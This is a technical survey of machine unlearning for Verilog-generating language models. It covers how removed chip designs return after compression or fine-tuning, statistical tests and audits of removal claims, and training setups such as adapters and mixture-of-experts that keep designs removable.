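| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
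| Clean model | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| GA with a retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the GA and NPO models with a retain loss score within two points of the clean model, which most evaluations would count as success. When compressed to 4 bits, they reproduce most of the books, while the clean model's score doesn't change. GA alone stayed at zero because it had destroyed the model. Across the methods with a retain loss, the average share of forgotten knowledge that remained rose from 21% before compression to 83% after. These two averages seem to use different denominators. For GA with a retain loss on the books, Zhang and colleagues report 89% after compression, which matches its score of 75.6 divided by the compressed original model's 85.3. Two more sophisticated rounding methods gave similar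 results on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy, raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. With NPO and a retain loss, the overlap with the books was then zero both before and after compression. But the score on retained knowledge fell from 57.0 to 46.1, and with GA a standard measure of truthfulness dropped from 35.1 to 0.2. The NPO model could also still answer questions about the books, scoring 31.2 against the clean model's 28.9, so it had mainly lost their wording.

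The easiest check for a chip firm is to compress the unlearned, sensitive and clean models to 4 bits and rerun the leakage tests it already uses.

### A relearning test for 703 private modules

SALAD, Liang and colleagues and CircuitGuard report no relearning test, and no such test on a hardware model seems to have appeared by October 2026. One could follow Deeb and Roger's design, with the clean model as the control. For the 703 modules in VeriLeaky and SALAD, it might run like this:

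1. Sort the modules by project, and use Dolos to find near copies that belong to different projects. Divide everything into five groups of about 141, keeping each project and its near copies together.
2. Take the sensitive, clean and unlearned models, and fine-tune a copy of each on four of the groups, about 562 modules. Use the same order, learning rate and number of steps for all three.
3. At fixed intervals, ask each copy for the modules in the fifth group, ten times each, and compare the answers with the originals by formal equivalence.
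4. Repeat until every group has been the fifth one, and run the whole procedure at several learning rates, keeping the highest recovery.

The results might look like this. The starting figures for the clean and sensitive models are the ten-try match rates from VeriLeaky, and the other figures are invented.

| Model | Before extra training | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29% | 30% | 33% |
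| Sensitive | 40% | 41% | 42% |
| Unlearned, method A | 29% | 38% | 41% |
| Unlearned, method B | 29% | 30% | 33% |

Before the extra training, methods A and B both look perfect. Afterwards, the share of the private advantage that has returned is

$$\frac{m_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{clean}}}{m_{\text{sensitive}}-m_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $m$ is the match rate. After 50 steps this is $(38-30)/(41-30)$, or 73%, for method A and zero for method B. Without the clean model, the tester would also have charged method B with a four-point recovery by step 200, when all it did was learn more about the firm's style. A result well below the clean model's would point to over-forgetting, or to a method that has made the model hard to train.

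All 703 modules are barely enough to detect a difference between match rates of 30% and 38%. The standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points over all the modules but 5.6 points over a single group of 141, so testing only one group would miss method A's failure fairly often. The real uncertainty is larger because modules from the same project are similar. The five rounds require 15 fine-tuning runs at each learning rate and about 21,000 equivalence checks at each interval.

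The tester should also separately list any module that the sensitive model reproduces but the clean model never does. Formality's 80% match rule is lenient for this purpose, and requiring every port and register to match would lower the clean model's baseline match rate.

Passing a retraining test would not prove that the designs are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. To check that their test can detect deliberate hiding, they taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget them by changing only the second half, while requiring it to keep other birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

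A firm with a clean model could use that model, so the test makes most sense as a trial of the unlearning method. The firm would run the test once, on designs for which it can afford to retrain a clean model, and then apply the same settings to later removal requests.

### Methods meant to last

The most convincing results so far come from moving the model's behaviour into new weights. After unlearning, Lee and colleagues used distillation, training a fresh, randomly initialised model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new model therefore had no leftover weights from the forgotten material. It relearned that material much more slowly than the unlearned model, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without it. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation worked less well after RMU, which left the model with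 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, than after another method, which left it with 80% and 1.3%.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one only partly before distilling into it:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). A larger $\alpha$ gives more protection but requires more training to repair the model. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. If that ratio held for Llama 3.1 8B, and Liang and colleagues' figure of 1.46 million GPU hours for retraining is right, the method would take about 0.9 to 1.2 million GPU hours. A firm whose designs entered only in fine-tuning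 can go back to the base model with far less compute. Distillation could work for a firm that no longer has its retain set, since the base model never saw the private modules and could learn from the unlearned model's answers to ordinary requests. The base model would also learn any private design that still appeared in those answers.

Yoon and colleagues instead change the forget set, paraphrasing each question to be forgotten in varied forms before unlearning, so that later training on similarly worded text has less in common with what the model forgot. This reduced recovery, sped up forgetting and did less harm to the model's other abilities. Verilog can also be varied to some extent, for example by renaming signals, reordering declarations or writing an adder as individual gates, but its fixed grammar limits how different two versions can look.

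Xu and colleagues found one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without collapse. The method combined GA and a retain loss with a rule that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a large loss for a result described as targeted. The extra training contained none of the forgotten text, whereas in their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

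Several 2026 papers report partial success at the same goal. Models unlearned with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned the invented authors more slowly than models unlearned with GA, NPO or refusal training, but faster than a retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) left almost no trace of the invented authors in ordinary tests, but its forgetting weakened after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set.

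*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures success by how slowly a model relearns the removed material, and adds noise during unlearning to slow it down. Deeb and Roger had already criticised relearning time as a measure because a method can make fine-tuning harder without removing anything. When they tested one such defence, trying a wider range of learning rates and training lengths let fine-tuning recover as much as it did on the original model. A model that resists training would also be of little use to a chip firm that plans to keep training it.

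A firm that keeps control of its weights can instead repeat the unlearning, which takes less compute. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method and two others, including RMU, on a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge. With all three, nearly all of the lost performance returned within 200 steps of fine-tuning. Its own method held up best against training on Wikipedia text but not against training on related documents, which for a chip firm would be its next batch of Verilog. The study suggests storing the change in weights that the unlearning made and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning. This takes very little compute, but the firm can't do it once a customer has the weights and does the fine-tuning.

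## What an outside check can and cannot establish

A relearning test needs the model's weights, and a fair one also needs a clean model. The people with the most reason to doubt a removal often have neither. Suppose a company licenses a multiplier design to a customer, who trains a Verilog model on it without permission and then promises to remove the design. What the licensor can find out depends on how much of the model and its history the customer lets it inspect.

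### Four levels of access

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Ask for the design many times and compare the answers | Whether the model has lost the design or a filter is blocking it |
| Token probabilities | Run membership tests and calculate the chance of an exact copy | How likely a reworded copy is |
| Full weights | Retrain or compress a copy, and search for inputs that bring the design out | Whether the design was in the training data |
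| Training records | See which files went into each step and rerun some steps | Whether the records are true |

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, most published evaluations assume a tester who can only send prompts, which is too weak an assumption for most real deployments.

Token probabilities help most with rare leaks. If the tokens of a 200-token module average a probability of 0.95, the model writes the module word for word about once in 28,500 attempts. A tester would need about 85,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one copy, but can calculate the rate by running the text through the model once. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) measured memorised songs and books this way in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, counting a 100-character passage as extractable if the model, given the 100 characters before it, would write it exactly at least once in a thousand attempts.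 Sampling is still necessary for renamed copies of a circuit, because calculating their rate would require adding up the probabilities of every possible rewording.

A tester who has the weights can also search for an input that makes the model produce the design. The search can directly adjust the lists of numbers that the model converts its tokens into, so the input doesn't have to consist of words. A strong enough search might force the design out of a model that was never trained on it, so the tester needs to run the same search on such a model too.

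Testing can expose the design. To calculate the probability that the model assigns to the design, the licensor has to upload the full text to the customer's server, and even a detailed prompt describes the circuit. A neutral auditor who holds both the design and the model would avoid exposing the design to the customer, if both companies trust the auditor.

### What a run of clean samples shows

Suppose a tester asks for one design $n$ times and no answer contains it. If the true leak rate is $p$ per answer, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is

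$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is a special case of a bound that *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) recommends for leaks that either happen or don't.

| Samples of one design, none leaking | Leak rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the ten samples does leak, the upper limit rises to 39%.

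A tester who samples each of the 703 private modules from *SALAD* ten times and finds no leak in the 7,030 answers might report a leak rate below 0.04%. That figure bounds only the average leak rate across modules. If one module leaks in 26% of answers to requests for it and the other 702 never leak, the average is 0.037%, and the test would still find no leak about 5% of the time.

To show that the rate is at most 1% for each module, the tester needs about 300 answers per module, or 210,000 in all. Each of those 703 bounds still has a 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all of them hold, the tester needs 951 answers per module, or about 670,000 in all, and has to compare every one with the original.

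The formula also shows that a clean run of $n$ samples gives little assurance about a user who sends $n$ requests. At the maximum rate, the chance that at least one of the next $n$ answers leaks is $1-(1-p_{\max})^n$, which is 95%. So a vendor that tests each design 300 times and finds no leaks can't rule out a leak to a customer who asks 300 times.

These figures apply only to one prompt at one set of sampling settings. Other wordings or temperatures may have different leak rates, which the test hasn't measured.

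### Bounding partial leaks

Most leaked designs would be incomplete, so a yes-or-no count requires an arbitrary cutoff. Scholten and colleagues therefore score each answer from 0 (nothing leaked) to 1 (everything leaked) and bound the whole distribution of scores. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of $n$ sampled answers that score at most $x$. With 95% confidence, the chance that the next answer scores above $x$ is at most

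$$1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The square-root term, which is added to the observed share, is 0.39 for ten answers and 0.039 for a thousand. For a circuit, the score could be the share of ports and registers that match the private module. If 20 of 1,000 answers score above 60%, the true chance of such an answer is at most 2% + 3.9%, or 5.9%. If none do, the limit is 3.9%, much looser than the 0.3% from the yes-or-no formula, but the bound holds for every cutoff at once, so the tester can choose the cutoff after seeing the results.

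A simpler score, proposed for use during development, is the mean leakage plus twice the standard deviation. Suppose one model leaks 1% of a design in every answer, and another leaks the whole design in one answer out of 100 and nothing in the other 99. Both have a mean of 0.01, but the score is 0.01 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, the only one that reveals a working circuit.

Scholten and colleagues found that ordinary random sampling recovered most or all of the supposedly forgotten information from models treated with the leading unlearning methods they tested. Evaluations that looked only at each model's single most likely answer had wrongly suggested that the unlearning had worked. Their remedy trains the model to give less varied answers to forget-set prompts while preserving variety elsewhere. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises what appears to be this approach, arguing that a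 model should keep its variety and never produce the sensitive tokens. It also criticises averaging leakage over single answers, because an attacker can ask repeatedly.

None of these bounds accounts for the clean model. The tester has to sample both models and compare their distributions, and uncertainty in both makes small differences hard to establish.

### Why the weights can't prove that a firm removed a design

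Suppose the customer hands over the finished weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that weights can't prove removal, because a firm could have reached the same weights with or without the data. The argument has five steps:

1. A training step moves the weights by the average of the updates from a batch of examples, so the choice of examples matters only through that average.
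2. Averages over large batches lie close together. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from a single example, the average over $b$ examples is at least $\varepsilon$ away from its expected value with probability at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$.
3. For a batch that contained the private module, there is therefore often a batch without it that moves the weights almost identically.
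4. Anyone who reruns a training step to check it has to accept a small error, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.
5. The firm can go through its original training log, swap out every batch that contained the module, and leave every saved copy of the weights as it was. The altered log passes the check and ends at the same weights.

Forging means producing a second valid training history for the same model, one that leaves out the module. If it works, no one can tell from the weights which history is real, so a firm could claim to have unlearned the module without changing the model.

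The third step is the most doubtful for chip designs. Thudi and colleagues tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and left language models to future work. For single training steps that had used a chosen image, they sampled other batches at random and kept the one whose update matched most closely. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the real ones by about a millionth. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 images. But images of the same digit are much alike, and the proof assumes that the replacements come from the same source as the originals. A private cryptographic block may push the weights in a direction that no batch of simple public exercises can imitate, especially if the batches are small.

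For some purposes, there is nothing to remove from a model that could have reached the same weights without the module. If a public copy of the module would have taught the model the same thing, the owner has lost little that was secret. But a contract may require the firm to stop using a particular file, and whether the firm has complied depends on what it did, even if the model could have reached the same weights without that file.

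Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim to have unlearned something can only be a claim about a process. To support it, the firm has to show that its procedure removes the data's influence and provide evidence that it ran the procedure. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, because the auditor doesn't have that model, and proposes a statistical independence test instead.

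Tests can still disprove a claim of removal. If an unlearned model keeps writing a private multiplier and clean models never do, the claim that it behaves like a clean model is false, whatever its training log contains. Repeated failures to disprove a claim make it more believable, but tests can't establish which files the firm used.

### Training logs and planted markers

The obvious evidence of how a model was trained is a log. In a scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the examples and settings used for each step, and a checker reruns selected steps. The scheme was designed to prove who trained a model. A thief with only the final weights would find it very hard to invent a plausible log, but a firm that wants to hide that it trained on a particular file already has a genuine log and only needs to change some of the steps.

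A digital signature shows who issued a log and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its entries were true. Thudi and colleagues note that forbidding changes to a log wouldn't help, because the firm could write a new one. Depositing fingerprints of the saved weights with a third party before any removal request would expose the simplest kind of forgery, which leaves those weights unchanged. A firm could get around this check by retraining from scratch with the design still in the data and then forging the new log.

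One proposed check is verifiable computation, in which a firm proves mathematically which data went into a calculation. The firm could still find substitute batches of data and run the verified calculation on those, so an auditor would also need control over where the data came from. The proofs would probably take too much computation for an ordinary user to check, so a regulator might have to do it.

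The licensor can also plant evidence in advance, for example by putting a harmless 32-bit constant with a random value into each delivered copy of the multiplier. A model that never saw the file has about a one in four billion chance of guessing the constant, so a single answer containing it is strong evidence of training on that copy. After the promised removal, the licensor asks again to see whether the model still produces the constant.

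If the constant no longer appears, that is much weaker evidence, and the sampling limits also apply. A customer who finds the constant could also make the model forget it and keep the rest of the multiplier. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) mentions a verification scheme of this general kind, called Athena, and cites later work showing that a dishonest provider can fool such schemes.

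### Guarantees with ε and δ

Certified unlearning tries to prove that a procedure works before anyone runs it. It compares two random outcomes, the weights $X$ after unlearning and the weights $Y$ from a reference procedure that never used the forget set. An $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee states that for every set $S$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[X\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Here $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, so it isn't on the same scale as the 2% tolerance for matching a clean model's answers. With $\delta=0$, someone who examines the weights and guesses which procedure produced them can be right at most 52.5% of the time if $\varepsilon=0.1$, 73% if $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.3% if $\varepsilon=5$.

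Because the guarantee covers the weights, it also covers anything a person later does with them, including further training and compression. A small $\varepsilon$ would therefore settle most of the questions that testing the model with prompts leaves open.

No such guarantee currently covers a large language model. Most proofs require a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss has a far more complicated shape. Proofs that don't require convexity put conditions on how the firm trains the model. One, for a method called rewind-to-delete, assumes that every training step uses the whole data set. Scholten and colleagues add that certified methods generally require the developer to plan for removal during training, so they don't help with existing models.

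A common way to guarantee unlearning is to add enough random noise to every weight to hide the distance $\Delta$ between the unlearned and the retrained weights. With $\varepsilon$ near 1 and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the standard formula calls for noise with a standard deviation of about $4.8\Delta$ on each weight. Across the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the noise vector has a length of about $4.8\Delta\times\sqrt{8\times10^9}$, or 430,000 times $\Delta$. The model could remain usable only if $\Delta$ were tiny, and proofs that it is tiny usually require a convex training loss, which language models don't have.

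Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that can disprove such a guarantee. In the simplest version, the auditor takes two batches of data, trains on one of them chosen at random, runs the unlearning method and guesses from the result which batch was used. Under a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ with $\delta=0$, both results are within $\varepsilon$ of the reference and so within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The auditor can therefore be right at most $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$ of the time. If the long-run success rate is 95%, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\tfrac12\ln 19$, or 1.47. The full version uses more batches, which lets it detect larger values of $\varepsilon$.

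The audit covered a small image classifier and a small network trained on Shakespeare's plays. One unlearning method, which uses second derivatives of the loss, has a proven guarantee for convex losses. The proof doesn't apply to the image classifier, where the audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 142.5, too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. For gradient ascent followed by ordinary training on the retained data, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ was 79.5 on the image classifier but only 0.17 on the Shakespeare network.

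Low audit readings are hard to interpret. The audit gave a value near zero for a certified method even when the researchers set it to guarantee only $\varepsilon=10^5$, which is practically no protection. The method may have forgotten much better than its proof required, or the audit may have been too weak to detect what remained. On simple convex problems, where the researchers expected the audit to match the guarantee more closely, it gave a reading of about 10 for a guarantee of $\varepsilon=800$.

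The audit needs the training and unlearning code, the starting weights and the order of the data, which is far more than the licensor in the example would get. It also needs repeated runs. The researchers trained and unlearned 60 times to test the uncertified methods, and used about 1,100 runs to test the certified one. A chip firm could manage 60 short fine-tuning runs, so it could test its unlearning method this way on designs that aren't secret. The result would apply only to the method, and the firm would still have to show that it used that method on the real model.

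### When the forget set is incomplete

A firm can run a sound method correctly and still leave a design in the model because it didn't list every file that contains the design. Jha and colleagues studied this problem with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. In the benchmark, a removal request names a song, and whoever handles the request has to find the training text that lets the model recite it.

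That text is widely scattered. Five-word sequences found in one training collection covered 94% of *Never Gonna Give You Up*, and matching passages appeared in at least 147 documents, including a Python file, a newspaper report and a restaurant review. Some matching text can be older than the work. A song by The Weeknd overlapped with a collection compiled before the song was released, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

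The researchers asked models to forget 50 works at a time. They built one kind of forget set by searching the training data for overlapping text, and another directly from the full text of the works. The table's search-based results use a standard keyword search. The table gives averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B. UNDIAL trains a model on an adjusted version of its own outputs.

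| Forget set | Method | Drop in extractable passages, requested works | Drop in extractable passages, other works | General ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Full text | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Full text | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |
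| Full text | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |

Whenever a method removed nearly all of the requested text, it also removed most of the text that nobody had asked to remove. Jha and colleagues think this is because works share so many phrases. The methods may also have made the models less likely to recite anything. The study has no retrained model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the loss was appropriate. The forget sets differed in size as well as in text, which changed the number of training steps.

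Chip designs enter a model through fewer channels than songs do, and a firm can search its own archive. But one design still appears there in many forms. Engineers copy a module into the next project and widen a port, or split it into two. They also write testbenches, programs that check a circuit in simulation. This is part of one for the 4-bit counter `counter4`:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n)
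  if (!rst_n) expected <= 4'd0;
  else        expected <= expected + 4'd1;

always @(negedge clk)
  if (count !== expected) $display("mismatch");
```

The first block is the whole counter under another name. If `counter4` is in the forget set and its testbench is in the retain set, the retain loss restores the design that the forget loss removes. The documentation causes a similar problem. A sentence such as "the multiplier uses Barrett reduction in three pipeline stages" shares almost no text with the Verilog, but it may give a competitor the part that matters.

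A text search finds near copies, and Dolos finds copies with renamed identifiers, but neither connects a specification to a circuit. Project records would help more, because they show which modules contain others, which testbench belongs to which module and which document describes it. But listing everything in a project would include standard bus interfaces that other projects also use, and making the model forget those would damage its ability to write ordinary Verilog.

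The test questions can be incomplete too. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that the 100 questions in *MUSE* covered 0.8% of the knowledge in its news articles and 7.1% in its books. The paper's tool, LUCID, converts both the forget set and the retain set into lists of facts, each made of two things and the relation between them. It deletes facts that appear in both lists, which removed about a third. A language model then writes about four questions on each remaining fact. This produced 69,609 questions for the news articles and 111,855 for the books.

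The researchers report finding about a thousand times as many cases of remembered knowledge as before, but most of that increase probably comes from asking about a thousand times as many questions. Deleting the shared facts from the test is more useful for chip firms, because the test then doesn't penalise a model for things it was supposed to know. When the researchers left those facts in, the unlearned models' overlap with the correct answers rose from 19.7% to 26.1%.

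Software can read many of the facts directly from Verilog code, such as which module contains which, how wide each port is and how many register stages lie between input and output. LUCID needs a language model to extract facts from prose, and recognises a shared fact only if both lists record it in the same form. A chip firm could build its list from the private modules, delete everything that also holds for its public designs, and ask the clean and unlearned models about what remains. Some questions would cover design choices that no customer could guess from published work. A model that keeps answering these correctly still holds the private information, even if it never prints a line of the original code.

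## Ways to keep designs removable from the start

A firm that removes a design by editing its model can never fully prove that the design is gone. Rebuilding the model without the design, when possible, avoids most of this difficulty and often takes little compute.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

If private designs entered a model only through fine-tuning, the firm can unlearn them exactly by repeating the fine-tuning from the base model without them. Wang and colleagues made the clean model in *SALAD* this way, with three passes over the public RTLCoder data. The firm doesn't have to repeat pre-training, which accounts for the 1.46 million GPU hours that Liang and colleagues cite. The introduction to *SALAD* calls complete retraining "prohibitively expensive", which is true when it includes pre-training.

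Neither group reports how long its fine-tuning took, but the number of tokens gives a rough idea. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The RTLCoder data and the 703 private modules together make about 27,700 examples. If every example had 2,048 tokens, the most that Liang and colleagues allowed, three passes would cover 170 million tokens. At the speed of pre-training, that takes

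$$1.46\times10^6\times\frac{1.7\times10^8}{1.5\times10^{13}}\approx 17\ \text{GPU hours}.$$

Small jobs use hardware less efficiently, but even ten times this figure is only a week on one GPU. In *VeriLeaky*, Wang and colleagues compared 34 fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

A retrained model will answer some prompts differently, so the firm has to repeat its quality tests. The model also relearns whatever the firm forgets to leave out of the training data, such as a testbench that contains the removed circuit.

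Approximate unlearning is still useful when the designs went in during pre-training or early in a long series of later training stages. Without it, removing a design that entered during ChipNeMo's 20,500 GPU hours of training on internal documents would require Nvidia to repeat all of that training. Approximate unlearning also makes sense when the firm has lost the records or public data it needs to repeat the fine-tuning, or when removal requests come too often to retrain for each one, as they would at several a day but not at several a year.

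### Checkpoints and shards

A firm can avoid retraining from scratch by training on its projects one after another and saving a checkpoint after each. To remove project 7 of ten, for example, it goes back to the checkpoint after project 6 and trains on projects 8, 9 and 10. If every project is equally likely to be withdrawn, this takes half as much training on average as starting over. Putting the projects most likely to be withdrawn at the end reduces the retraining further. The firm also has to delete the old checkpoints from project 7 onward, since they still contain the design.

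Training in sequence lowers quality, because later material tends to overwrite earlier material. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added mathematics, programming, tool use and safety to a general model with 7 billion weights. Adding them one after another gave an average score of 45.3 across seven test categories, compared with 47.8 for training on all of them together.

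Sharding divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The system then combines the models' predictions, for example by averaging their probabilities for the next token. Removing a design requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. With ten shards, this retraining takes a tenth of the work of retraining on all the data, but each model has seen only a tenth of the data, and every answer requires running all ten.

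If all ten models need the 27,000 public examples as well as their 70 private modules, retraining one shard takes almost as long as retraining a single model on everything. A chip firm should therefore train on the public data once, save that checkpoint, and start every shard from it.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement in *FlexOlmo*, but divided the data by subject instead of at random. Averaging the separately trained models gave a score of 43.4 over eight groups of tests, compared with 51.5 for one model trained on all the data with about twice the compute. On the programming tests alone, the scores were 22.3 and 27.0.

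### One adapter for each project

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the firm trains while the main model stays frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Training on a project changes only that project's $A$ and $B$, and deleting them restores the original model exactly. Giving each customer a separate adapter also prevents leaks between customers, because the server never loads one customer's adapter to answer another customer's requests.

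In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested adapters on four specialist subjects. One was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private codebase. The researchers trained a core model with 800 million weights on general text and mainstream code, then froze it and trained one adapter per subject on about 40 million tokens. With a subject's adapter switched on, the model did about as well as one trained on that subject from the start.

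Performance generally fell when Roland and colleagues switched on more than one adapter at a time. This matters little if each customer uses only its own adapter, but a firm that wants one model to draw on twenty projects at once would need another approach. They also point out that their setting favoured adapters, because they had little specialist data and trained on it for only one pass.

GRAM builds a removable module for each subject into the model during pre-training, and these modules worked well together. In the experiment with Lisp, each batch of specialist data also had a 50% chance of updating the shared core. Deleting a module therefore does not remove everything the model learned from that module's data.

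Missing labels undermine adapters too. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data, the unlabelled specialist text went into the core model. They measured the knowledge left after removal as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss on the removed subjects. The share was 0.85 for adapters and 0.60 for GRAM, which tends to steer unlabelled text into the matching module. A chip firm would make the equivalent mistake by filing a private design in the public folder, which would train it into the base model under every adapter.

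### Models made of removable parts

FlexOlmo applies the same idea to much larger parts. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Each data owner takes a public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert on its own data, along with the expert's row in the router. For a token with activations $x$, the layer's output is

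$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}\text{softmax}\bigl(r(x)\bigr)_i\,M_i(x),$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$ and $r(x)$ holds the router's scores. An owner who withdraws takes out $M_i$ and its row. Nothing else in the model depends on that owner's data, so the removal is exact. When Shi and colleagues took out the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks.

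An optional step, tuning the shared router after merging, weakens this guarantee. For this tuning, each owner can pick public texts that resemble its private ones, so its private data influences the router through that choice. Strict removal would require tuning the router again without the texts that owner picked.

The four-expert FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on the tests where the single model scored 51.5. The largest drop was in programming, where it scored 17.3 against 27.0, which is worse than averaging separate models. Removable data can also leak while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for a model that had never seen the documents, 1.6% for one trained directly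 on them, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert switched on.

Morrison and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, extended the approach to later stages of training, where freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 that way and 46.4 when the layers that read and write tokens could change. They therefore let each expert adjust the shared layers and averaged the adjusted versions at the end. The combined model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for retraining everything together, though the gap was larger in programming, at 49.9 against 59.6.

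Dropping one of these experts leaves its influence in the averaged layers and in the router. But the firm trained each expert separately, so it can average the remaining experts' layers again and retrain the router, whose training used only 5% of the fine-tuning data. That should make the removal exact with little extra training.

*EMO* (2026) lets the division of data emerge during training, on the grounds that dividing it into fixed subjects limits the model's overall performance. This may give a better model, but it doesn't ensure that one company's designs end up in one removable part.

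A full expert is also far too large for this job. FlexOlmo's experts each have over 4 billion weights and were each trained on 50 billion tokens, whereas 703 modules of up to 2,048 tokens contain at most about 1.4 million tokens.

### Keeping the designs out of the weights

The firm can also keep its designs in a searchable store instead of training the model on them. When an engineer asks for a multiplier, a search program finds the closest modules in the store and adds their text to the prompt. To remove a design, the firm deletes its file, its entry in the search index, and any saved prompts that contain it. If nobody has trained the model on those prompts, its weights never held the design.

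A retrieval store can check who is asking and search only the projects that person may see. This works well for a company's own engineers but badly for outside customers, since a model with a private module in its prompt can copy that module word for word. The model also doesn't learn from the store. It gets only the few modules the search finds, so if the search misses the right one, the answer is no better than the base model's.

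### Hiding the design behind a key

Wang and colleagues tried a different defence in *VeriLeaky*, which was to train on a scrambled version of each module. Logic locking adds an extra input, the key, to a circuit, and the circuit works properly only with the right key value. Chip designers developed it to stop factories from copying their chips. The group used a tool called ASSURE, which locks constants, branches and operations. Here is a small module before locking:

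```verilog
module pick (input [3:0] a, input [3:0] b, output [3:0] y);
  assign y = (a > b) ? a + 4'd3 : b;
endmodule
```

Here it is with all three kinds of lock:

```verilog
module pick (input [3:0] a, input [3:0] b, input [5:0] key, output [3:0] y);
  wire [3:0] t = key[5] ? a + key[3:0] : a - key[3:0];
  assign y = ((a > b) ^ key[4]) ? t : b;
endmodule
```

Four bits of the key now replace the constant 3. Another bit can reverse the comparison, and the remaining bit chooses between the real addition and a dummy subtraction. The key `100011` gives the original circuit. So does `001101`, which subtracts 13, because in four bits that is the same as adding 3. Someone who obtains the code without a key has 64 possible keys to try, two of which work. The ports and the overall structure remain visible, so locking hides less when the secret is how the designer divided up the work.

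Wang and colleagues trained on locked modules, using the settings of their best earlier model and of a slightly weaker one. Leakage, measured by formal equivalence, fell by an average of 9.58 points with the best model's settings and 9.87 with the other's. The reduction ranged from about 3 to 14 points, depending on what they locked and whether the training prompts included the key.

These figures are hard to interpret because the group compared the answers with the locked modules instead of the originals. The model sometimes left out the locking. Such an answer could be a working copy of the original and still fail to match the locked version, so the test could count a leak as a success.

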